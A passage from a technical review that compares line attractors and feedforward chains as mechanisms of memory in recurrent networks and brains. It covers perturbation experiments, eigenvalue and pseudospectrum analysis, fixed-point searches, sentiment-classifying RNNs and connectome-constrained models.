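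The qualitative question requires much less. Kicking the network once along the late pattern and following the response for a whole trial tests whether the pattern persists. A random kick then tests whether the line attracts nearby states, because such a kick almost certainly has a component in every direction. If only activity along the line remains, no other direction persists. With 500 units, each component is only about 4% of the kick's size, so in practice the experimenter would have to repeat the test many times.

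### Interventional state-space models

These counts assume that the experimenter knows how each kick changes the state. In a brain recording, the state is hidden, so the experimenter must infer both it and the effect of the stimulation. State-space models, including the latent linear model that Qian and colleagues fitted, do this with hidden variables. In *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Interventional State Space Models*, Nejatbakhsh and Wang (2025) extended such models to experiments with stimulation. Their method outperformed an ordinary state-space model for both photostimulation in mouse cortex and electrical stimulation in monkey prefrontal cortex, but their theory covered only linear hidden dynamics.

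Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues (2026) extended it to nonlinear dynamics in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models*. In their model, an intervention overwrites a hidden variable and removes that variable's dependence on the past. They prove that if two models predict exactly the same data, noise affects every hidden variable, and the noise-free activity determines the hidden state, then one model must be a stretched, mixed and shifted version of the other. If, for every pair of hidden variables, some intervention overwrites exactly one of the two, the interventions remove the mixing, and the models can differ only in the order, scale and zero point of their variables.

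Separating every pair of hidden variables requires a different combination of interventions for each variable. Seven well-chosen interventions could separate a hundred variables, because seven on-off choices give 128 combinations.

Even the weaker result, which needs no interventions, would settle whether the system has a line attractor, because stretching, mixing and shifting the coordinates turns one attracting line of fixed points into another. But the result assumes unlimited data and a recording that captures the full hidden state, and Qian and colleagues' misdiagnosed chain violated the second assumption. It also assumes that the update is invertible near at least one state. The pure five-unit chain fails this condition because each update discards the value of its last stage, but a leaky chain sampled at short intervals meets it.

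Tolle and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems with two hidden variables each: a point attractor, a line attractor and a bistable system, the same three kinds that Galgali and colleagues had compared. Each training set had 40 trials of 20 seconds, with random interventions at an average rate of 0.75 per second, or about 600 in total. The model received ten channels of activity.

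A model with linear dynamics recovered the point attractor and the line attractor. On the bistable system it merged the two stable states into one, because a linear system cannot have two separate stable points. The nonlinear model recovered all three systems. However, the published flow fields come from the best of ten training runs. Tolle and colleagues selected the best run by comparison with the true system, which is impossible for a brain because its true dynamics are unknown.

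The usual measure of fit, how well the model reconstructs recorded activity, stayed near its maximum even when the hidden dynamics were wrong. The model's accuracy in predicting a whole trial from its starting state was a better guide to whether the dynamics were right. Recovery of the bistable system rose from near chance without interventions to near perfect with about 600, and varying the strength of the interventions helped more than varying their timing. The trends were similar for the line attractor.

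None of the three systems was a feedforward chain. Two hidden variables could represent only a two-stage chain, so the test gives little evidence of whether the method would find a long one. A model with too few hidden variables would presumably fail on a long chain in the way Qian and colleagues described.

The interventions also differ from the kicks above, which add to a unit's activity without erasing it. As Tolle and colleagues softened the interventions, recovery of the bistable system gradually worsened, and it was poor when the interventions were purely additive. An experimenter who uses additive kicks should therefore fit a model that treats them as additive, and cannot rely on this theorem's guarantee about the separate hidden variables.

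### What kicks have shown in brains

O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022), in *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*, kicked the motor cortex of monkeys while they reached for targets. The task doesn't require integration, but the experiment shows how kicks can decide between mechanisms that produce similar normal activity. They considered three:

- a reservoir, in which a kick in almost any direction sets off long-lasting activity
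- a path imposed from outside, to which the circuit quickly returns after any kick
- a small self-contained subspace, in which only the part of a kick that falls inside has a lasting effect

Exciting neurons with light for 200 milliseconds moved the activity further than the largest distance between any two states in normal reaches. The displacement decayed quickly once the light went off and didn't alter the reach, which is evidence against a reservoir. Electrical stimulation pulled the activity patterns for different reaches closer together, and the effect lasted for hundreds of milliseconds, which is evidence against an imposed path. In primary motor cortex, sessions with a stronger pull also showed larger changes in hand velocity.

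The light displaced activity far along directions in which it normally varies a lot, so a linear model fitted only to normal trials predicted a slow recovery, but the actual recovery was fast. O'Shea and colleagues attribute the mismatch to non-normal dynamics, which amplify activity in directions that don't control what happens next. The kick (2, −1) in the two-unit example fades for the same reason.

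A feedforward chain was not among the three mechanisms. A chain spread over most of the circuit's dimensions should have responded persistently to the light, much as a reservoir would, so the result is evidence against such a chain. The result does not rule out a chain within the small subspace, which had 15 to 25 dimensions in O'Shea and colleagues' network model. A chain with that many stages, each with a time constant of 100 milliseconds, could hold activity for about two seconds.

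Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) tested a proposed integrator more directly in *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*. They used light to stimulate selected neurons in the hypothalamus of mice watching other mice fight. When they stimulated neurons that contributed to the fitted line, successive pulses added up and the activity persisted. When they pushed the activity off the line, it soon returned. These results are hard to explain if the area only follows a slow input from elsewhere. They also count against a chain with a dominant last stage, if the stimulated neurons belonged only to that stage. But a long chain also sums pulses, so it remains a possible explanation if the stimulation reached its early stages too.

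Work on short-term memory in mouse motor cortex gives a chain more support. In *Targeted photostimulation uncovers circuit motifs supporting short-term memory* (2021), Daie, Svoboda and Druckmann stimulated groups of fewer than ten neurons and found responses that lasted for seconds and biased the animal's later choice. The result makes it unlikely that each neuron simply reflects outside input, but either an attractor or a chain could produce it. In a later analysis, *Feedforward amplification in recurrent networks underlies paradoxical neural coding* (2023), Daie and colleagues concluded that the choice signal grows as it passes through a sequence of activity patterns, which is a hidden chain of the kind Goldman proposed.

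### Do large kicks leave the network's normal range?

A large kick can drive a network into states it never normally occupies, where saturation or other nonlinear effects dominate, so the response may reveal little about normal operation. This cannot happen in a linear network, and in other networks an experimenter can check for it by halving the kick, which should halve the response. Delivering the same kick with opposite signs also helps, because taking half the difference between the two responses cancels any effect that is the same for both signs. Smaller kicks require more trials, about four times as many each time the size halves.

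The late-pattern test largely avoids the problem, since the network itself produces that pattern on normal trials.

O'Shea and colleagues tested a real circuit with electrical stimulation. They fitted a network model only to trials without stimulation, then gave it the state at the end of the stimulation and used it to predict the next 200 milliseconds. In most datasets the predictions correlated strongly with the recorded recovery, although the stimulated states were far from the normal ones. The same dynamics therefore seem to apply well outside the usual range in that part of the brain, but this need not hold for every integrator. Perturbations can also be too small to be informative, as the linear model's failure on the bistable system shows, because those that keep the system close to one stable state may never reveal the other.

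## Do the weights settle the question?

The weights settle the question for a linear network, because the matrices A, B and C determine every output it can produce. But eigenvalues, the usual summary of the weights, can suggest the wrong mechanism. A network may contain a line attractor that its output never uses, and a tiny extra connection can give a feedforward chain eigenvalues close to 1. For nonlinear networks, researchers look for states where activity stays constant or changes slowly, and how slow the change must be depends on the length of the trial.

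### Which modes reach the output

A mode is an eigenvector together with its eigenvalue. Suppose A has a full set of N eigenvectors r_i, with left eigenvectors l_i scaled so that l_iᵀ r_i = 1. The impulse response is then a sum over the modes:

h_k = m_1 λ_1^(k−1) + m_2 λ_2^(k−1) + … + m_N λ_N^(k−1),  where m_i = (C r_i)(l_iᵀ B)

The factor l_iᵀ B measures how strongly the input excites mode i, and C r_i measures how strongly the readout responds to it. If either is zero, the mode has no effect on the output. In a perfect integrator, the weights of the modes with eigenvalue 1 sum to 1, and the weights at any other eigenvalue sum to zero.

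The partly feedforward attractor from earlier sections has A = [1 1; 0 0.5] and readout weights (1, 1). With input weights (3, −1), both modes have a weight of 1, so h_k = 1 + 0.5^(k−1), which gives the same 2, 1.5, 1.25 as before. With input weights (2, −1), the input does not excite the mode with eigenvalue 1, and the output is 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on. The matrix, its eigenvalues and its line attractor are the same in both cases, but in the second the effect of every input decays to zero. Training would not remove such an unused attractor, because it causes no errors.

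### Why eigenvalues mislead in long chains

A tiny closing weight e can give a chain large eigenvalues, as the 25-unit chain in the discussion of recordings showed. The eigenvalues of a chain of N units are the solutions of λ^N = e, so they are evenly spaced on a circle of radius e^(1/N). For N = 100 and e = 0.001, the closing weight raises the radius from zero to 0.933 but does not change the outputs on trials of up to 100 steps.

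A mode with eigenvalue 0.933 decays with a time constant of about 14 steps, but the network holds a pulse perfectly for 100 steps, and its output then drops to a thousandth of the pulse in a single step. The mode weights explain the difference. The 0.933 mode has a weight of about 140, and since all the weights must add up to h_1 = 1, the other 99 modes cancel nearly all of it. Large weights that cancel are a sign that no single eigenvalue describes the output.

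Longer chains are more sensitive. In a chain of 500 stages, a closing weight of 10^−16, about the size of a computer's rounding error, produces eigenvalues of magnitude 0.93. Software that computes the eigenvalues of a long hidden chain may therefore report large values where the true ones are zero. Symmetric networks do not have this problem, because if a change to a symmetric matrix alters its output for every input pattern by at most 0.001 of that pattern's length, no eigenvalue moves by more than 0.001.

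The table shows how a 100-unit chain changes with e. Its last two columns are measures of non-normality.

| Closing weight e | Size of the eigenvalues | h_1 to h_100 | h_101 | Share of the squared weights in the eigenvalues | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0% | Infinite |
| 0.000001 | 0.871 | 1 | 0.000001 | 77% | 871,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.933 | 1 | 0.001 | 88% | 933 |
| 0.5 | 0.993 | 1 | 0.5 | 99% | 2 |
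| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |

### Four checks on the eigenvalues

The Schur form, described in the first section, can reveal a hidden chain, but its diagonal consists of the eigenvalues, so it is as sensitive as they are. With e = 0.001, 88% of the squared weight is on the diagonal, which makes the network look mostly self-sustaining.

The remedy is to accept an approximate Schur form, which means finding orthogonal patterns whose backward and self-sustaining entries are small enough to ignore, setting those entries to zero and rerunning the network. In the closed chain, the units themselves are such patterns. Setting the 0.001 entry to zero makes every eigenvalue zero but changes the response to a unit pulse by at most 0.001, so the eigenvalues of 0.933 contributed almost nothing to the memory.

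The pseudospectrum is a systematic version of the same idea. For a chosen tolerance ε, it is the set of all eigenvalues of matrices that differ from A by at most ε. With ε = 0.001, the pseudospectrum of the pure 100-unit chain includes every number of size up to 0.933, because each such number z is an eigenvalue of the chain with closing weight z^100. For the symmetric two-unit line attractor, it consists of two discs of radius 0.001, centred on 1 and 0.5. A sensible ε is the accuracy to which the weights are known, or the smallest change that matters for the task.

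The condition number in the table measures how far the eigenvectors are from being at right angles. It equals 1 for a normal matrix, and a change of size ε to the matrix can move the eigenvalues by at most ε times the condition number. For e = 0.001 this limit is 933 × 0.001, or 0.933, just enough to move every eigenvalue back to zero. A high condition number means that the eigenvalues are unreliable, but not that the network is a chain, since the attractor with A = [1 1; 0 0.5] is also non-normal.

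Simulating the network past the horizon is easier than any of these and harder to misread. The matrix A^k shows what happens to every starting state after k steps. For the closed chain, A^100 is exactly e times the identity matrix, so with e = 0.001, every state shrinks to a thousandth of its size in 100 steps. For the partly feedforward attractor, A^100 is almost exactly [1 2; 0 0], which gives the lasting effects of kicks described in the previous section. The choice of k matters because, for any k below 100, a pulse that starts in the first unit of the closed chain is still at full size.

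### Searching for fixed and slow points

A nonlinear network has no single matrix A, so researchers usually study it near its fixed points, where it behaves almost linearly. The standard method comes from Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*. If F(x) is the velocity of the state x without input, their method minimises

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

starting from many states that the network visits during the task. A fixed point has q = 0. Unlike ordinary simulation, the search also finds saddle points, which attract activity from some directions and repel it in others.

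At each point found, the analyst computes the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how a small change in each unit alters the velocity of every unit. Its eigenvalues have the same uses and weaknesses as those of a linear network. Sussillo and Barak noted that the method also works at a slow point, where the network still drifts slightly, if the linear part of the dynamics is larger than both the drift and the nonlinear part.

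Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to output the average of the last two input pulses, which requires it to remember two numbers. Their search found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with two modes that barely decayed. Only two points on the sheet were true fixed points, one stable and the other a saddle. When they ran the network without input for 1,000 seconds, activity drifted slowly across the sheet, but a normal trial took only about 30 seconds. They called the sheet an approximate plane attractor.

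### How slow is slow enough?

A cutoff on q limits how fast the state can be moving, but how far it can drift also depends on how long the trial lasts. With the definition above, the speed is √(2q). If the model's unit of time is a second, a point with q = 10^−4, the loosest cutoff that Sussillo and Barak used, would drift by 0.42 in a 30-second trial if it kept its speed and direction. With q = 10^−7, it would drift by only 0.013 in 30 seconds, but by 0.45 in 1,000 seconds.

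Cutoffs from different papers are hard to compare. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* required q < 10^−10, but defined q as the squared change of the whole state in one step, without the factor of ½. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) kept the 100 slowest of about 1,000 points for its stability analysis instead of using a fixed cutoff. Selecting by rank in this way returns 100 points even if the network has no slow region.

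With a loose cutoff, the search can find a line of slow points even in a pure chain. In a chain of 100 leaky stages, for example, activity can rise along a quarter of a sine wave, from near zero in the first stage to a maximum in the last. Neighbouring stages are then nearly equal, so each loses about as much as it receives. Scaled to length 1, this pattern has a speed of only 0.016 per time constant, and q is about 1.2 × 10^−4. Because q scales with the square of the activity, every multiple of the pattern between −0.9 and 0.9 meets a cutoff of 10^−4. The search would find this line, although activity placed on it drains out through the end of the chain.

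Linearization normally exposes this false attractor, because every eigenvalue of the chain corresponds to decay within one time constant. A weak closing connection would make that check less reliable, as in the linear case. Ságodi and colleagues propose a stricter criterion than slowness at individual points, requiring activity to return to the whole set of slow states much faster than it moves along the set. A theorem guarantees that such sets survive small changes to the weights and move only slightly. This explains an observation that Sussillo and Barak left unexplained. When they added random noise to the recurrent weights of their two-pulse network, the sheet of slow points stayed in roughly the same place, although all its points became faster.

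A search can also miss fixed points. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) describes a 128-unit network with 17 fixed points. One approximate method, designed for units with piecewise-linear responses, did not find all of them. For the low-rank networks it studies, the paper gives a method guaranteed to find every fixed point with a known amount of computation.

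### Following the memory along a real trial

The analyst can avoid fixed points altogether by linearizing around the states the network actually visits. If J_t is the Jacobian of the update at step t, then a small disturbance at step 1 has become, k steps later,

J_k … J_2 J_1 × (the original disturbance)

In a linear network every J_t equals A, so the product is A^k. Multiplying the product of the J_t by the readout weights on one side and the input weights on the other gives the effect of a small extra input on the output k steps later, which is the nonlinear counterpart of the impulse response. The calculation covers a finite time and needs no cutoff. It describes only the trial it is based on, so the analyst should repeat it for different inputs and extend some trials past the horizon.

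The product can differ greatly from what the separate Jacobians suggest. Let J_1 = [0 0; 1 0], which moves activity from unit 1 to unit 2, and J_2 = [0 1; 0 0], which moves it back. All the eigenvalues of both matrices are zero, but if the network alternates between them, a pulse in unit 1 returns there every second step and lasts forever.

Krishnamurthy, Can and Schwab (2022), in *Theory of Gating in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied the Jacobians of large random networks at states where the activity was still changing. An update gate multiplies each unit's rate of change, so a unit whose gate is nearly closed holds its activity regardless of its connections. As they made the gates more switch-like, many eigenvalues gathered at the value for which a disturbance neither grows nor decays. To check whether this persisted beyond a single moment, they computed the Lyapunov exponents, which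 are the average growth rates of disturbances over a long run. These also gathered near zero.

With perfectly switch-like gates, the networks were marginally stable over a wide range of connection strengths, from 2 to about 6.2 on the model's scale when the output gate was held constant, so they could integrate without the fine-tuning that an ordinary line attractor requires. Slow modes are therefore less surprising in gated networks, where long memory need not depend on precisely balanced feedback.

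### The line attractor in sentiment networks

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained four types of recurrent network to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. They concluded that the networks count positive and negative words along an approximate line attractor. Most of their detailed results come from an LSTM, a gated network, trained on Yelp reviews.

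The LSTM passed several of the checks above. Starting from states visited during the task, the search found about 500 points along a curve where q, here the average squared change per unit, was below 10^−8. At these points, a typical unit changed by at most 0.0001 per token (roughly a word), or less than 0.02 over an average review of 175 words. When the network received no input, its activity almost stopped changing within a few steps, as it should if the curve attracts nearby states.

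The slow mode also had a substantial mode weight. Positive and negative words excited it in opposite directions, and neutral words hardly excited it at all. Its right eigenvector pointed along the line, which was aligned with the readout. The attractor was therefore in use. The mode's time constant was about 1,000 tokens, so if the linear description holds, a word at the start of an average review keeps about 84% of its effect to the end.

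The eigenvalues also make a disguised chain unlikely. The next two modes had time constants of about 100 tokens, and the rest decayed faster. A nearly closed chain of equal links would have eigenvalues of equal magnitude, and a chain of 200 stages would need a closing weight of 0.82 for that magnitude to be 0.999. A chain with unequal or amplifying links could have a different pattern, so this argument is strong but not conclusive.

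Linearization worked less well over long periods. One step of the linear approximation differed from the real network's next state by about 10%, and the errors accumulated until the two paths diverged. A classifier built from the linearized network was much less accurate than the original, although a linear model trained directly was only about 3% worse than the LSTM. The time constant of 1,000 tokens therefore describes the neighbourhood of individual slow points, not how long the full network keeps a word's effect. A product of Jacobians along real reviews could measure that, but Maheswaranathan and colleagues did not report one or report removing the slow mode. One of the other networks, an ungated one trained on Yelp reviews, was an exception because it developed an unstable oscillation.

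Later papers described the same mechanism but weakened the claim that the points are fixed. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) found a one-dimensional set of slow points, each with a single mode near 1, in a gated network trained on a simplified version of the task. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, extended the analysis to tasks with more than two classes. They defined a fixed point as one that barely moves over the length of a typical text, and acknowledged that their experiments could not determine whether any point was exactly fixed. In a network that sorted news articles into three classes, the slow points formed a triangle and were slowest near its corners.

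Aitken and colleagues also found networks that predicted star ratings better than chance without slow modes, but could not explain how. A strong penalty on large weights had reduced the set of slow points from a plane to a line and then to a single point, and no mode lasted as long as a typical review. A likely reason for the networks' success is that the last few words of a review give some information about its rating. Another possible explanation is a hidden chain, which would also have no eigenvalues near 1. Computing a product of Jacobians would distinguish between the two explanations.

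*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) re-examines a line attractor reported in a network trained on a different task, context-dependent decisions. It identifies the line as an attracting curve that contains two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. Activity on the curve eventually drifts to one end or the other, so the curve acts as a slow memory on short trials but as a choice between two states on long ones. The original description of the sentiment networks is still in use. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026), for example, describes them as moving along a line of stable fixed points.

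### When a network uses both mechanisms

A network can also divide its memory between the two mechanisms. Suppose the input goes both to a single self-sustaining unit and to the first stage of an N-stage chain. The readout multiplies the self-sustaining unit's activity by a and the activity of every chain unit by 1 − a. The impulse response is then

h_k = a + (1 − a) = 1 for k up to N, and h_k = a afterwards.

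The network integrates perfectly within the horizon for every value of a. For a five-stage chain with a = 0.6, a unit pulse gives the following outputs.

| Network | Steps 1 to 5 | Step 6 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 0.6 |
| Without the self-sustaining unit | 0.4 | 0 |
| Without the chain | 0.6 | 0.6 |

For such a network, the useful question is how much of the memory each mechanism holds. The output left after the horizon gives *a* directly, as does the weight of the mode with eigenvalue 1. Removing either part gives the same answer within a short trial. Longer trials are needed to tell this network from a chain with a closing weight of 0.6, because their outputs match for ten steps. At step 11 the closed chain falls to 0.36, while the mixed network stays at 0.6.

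Since every value of a fits the training data equally well, the training procedure determines which one results. Suppose gradient descent trains only the readout weights, starting from zero, on white-noise inputs and trials of N steps. The self-sustaining unit contributes to all N values of the impulse response, while each chain unit contributes to just one, so the self-sustaining unit's weight grows N times as fast. Training ends with a = N/(N + 1), which is 0.83 for a five-stage chain and 0.99 for a hundred-stage one, so a small share of the memory remains in the chain. This is a simple example of the bias towards attractors discussed earlier.

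The shares are harder to define when one mechanism feeds the other. For example, a five-stage chain might pass its last unit's activity to a sixth unit that keeps it forever, with a readout that sums all six. This network is a perfect integrator at every trial length, and its mode with eigenvalue 1 has a weight of 1. On a five-step trial, however, the memory never leaves the chain, so removing the sixth unit has no effect until step 6, while removing the chain leaves no output. Both measures are correct, but the mode weight describes what the network will eventually retain, and removing units shows which ones hold the memory during the trial.

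### What a wiring diagram leaves open

Researchers can read every weight in an artificial network. For some small brains, they have a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and by how many synapses. The connectome does not include each neuron's physiological properties, such as its gain (how strongly it responds to a given input).

If the wiring contained no loops, no choice of gains could create a self-sustaining pattern, and only the neurons' own properties could hold a memory for longer than activity takes to pass through the network. With loops, the mechanism can depend on the gains. In the 100-unit chain with a closing weight of 0.001, raising every unit's gain by about 7% moves the eigenvalues from 0.933 to 1. The network then integrates indefinitely if the readout weights shrink along the chain to compensate for the growing activity. An anatomist who knew every connection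 but could not measure gains to within 7% could not distinguish this integrator from a chain that loses its memory after 100 steps.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this uncertainty with pairs of networks. A "teacher" network represented the brain circuit, and a "student" network had the same connections but unknown gains and other single-neuron properties. The full paper, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, concludes that a connectome often does not determine the dynamics of a network that performs a given task.

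Once the student matched recordings from a small subset of the teacher's units, it predicted the activity of the other units well above chance, including in models based on the fruit fly's head-direction system and the larva's motor circuit. Students that were not given the connections failed, much like the models that Qian and colleagues fitted to partial recordings. The number of recorded neurons required depended on how many dimensions the activity had, not on the size of the network. A line attractor's activity is mostly one-dimensional, but a long chain's activity can have as many dimensions as the chain has stages, so Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's result suggests that a chain would require recordings from many more neurons.

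Researchers can also fill in the missing properties by training the model to perform the circuit's presumed task. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, models with the full connectome but random single-cell and synapse properties correctly predicted whether cells preferred light or dark, but predicted their preferred direction of motion poorly until the models were trained on a task. But if an integrator model is trained on short trials and its wiring allows both mechanisms, it can perform the task equally well with gains that make it an attractor or gains that make it a chain, so the mechanism it ends up with again depends on the training procedure.
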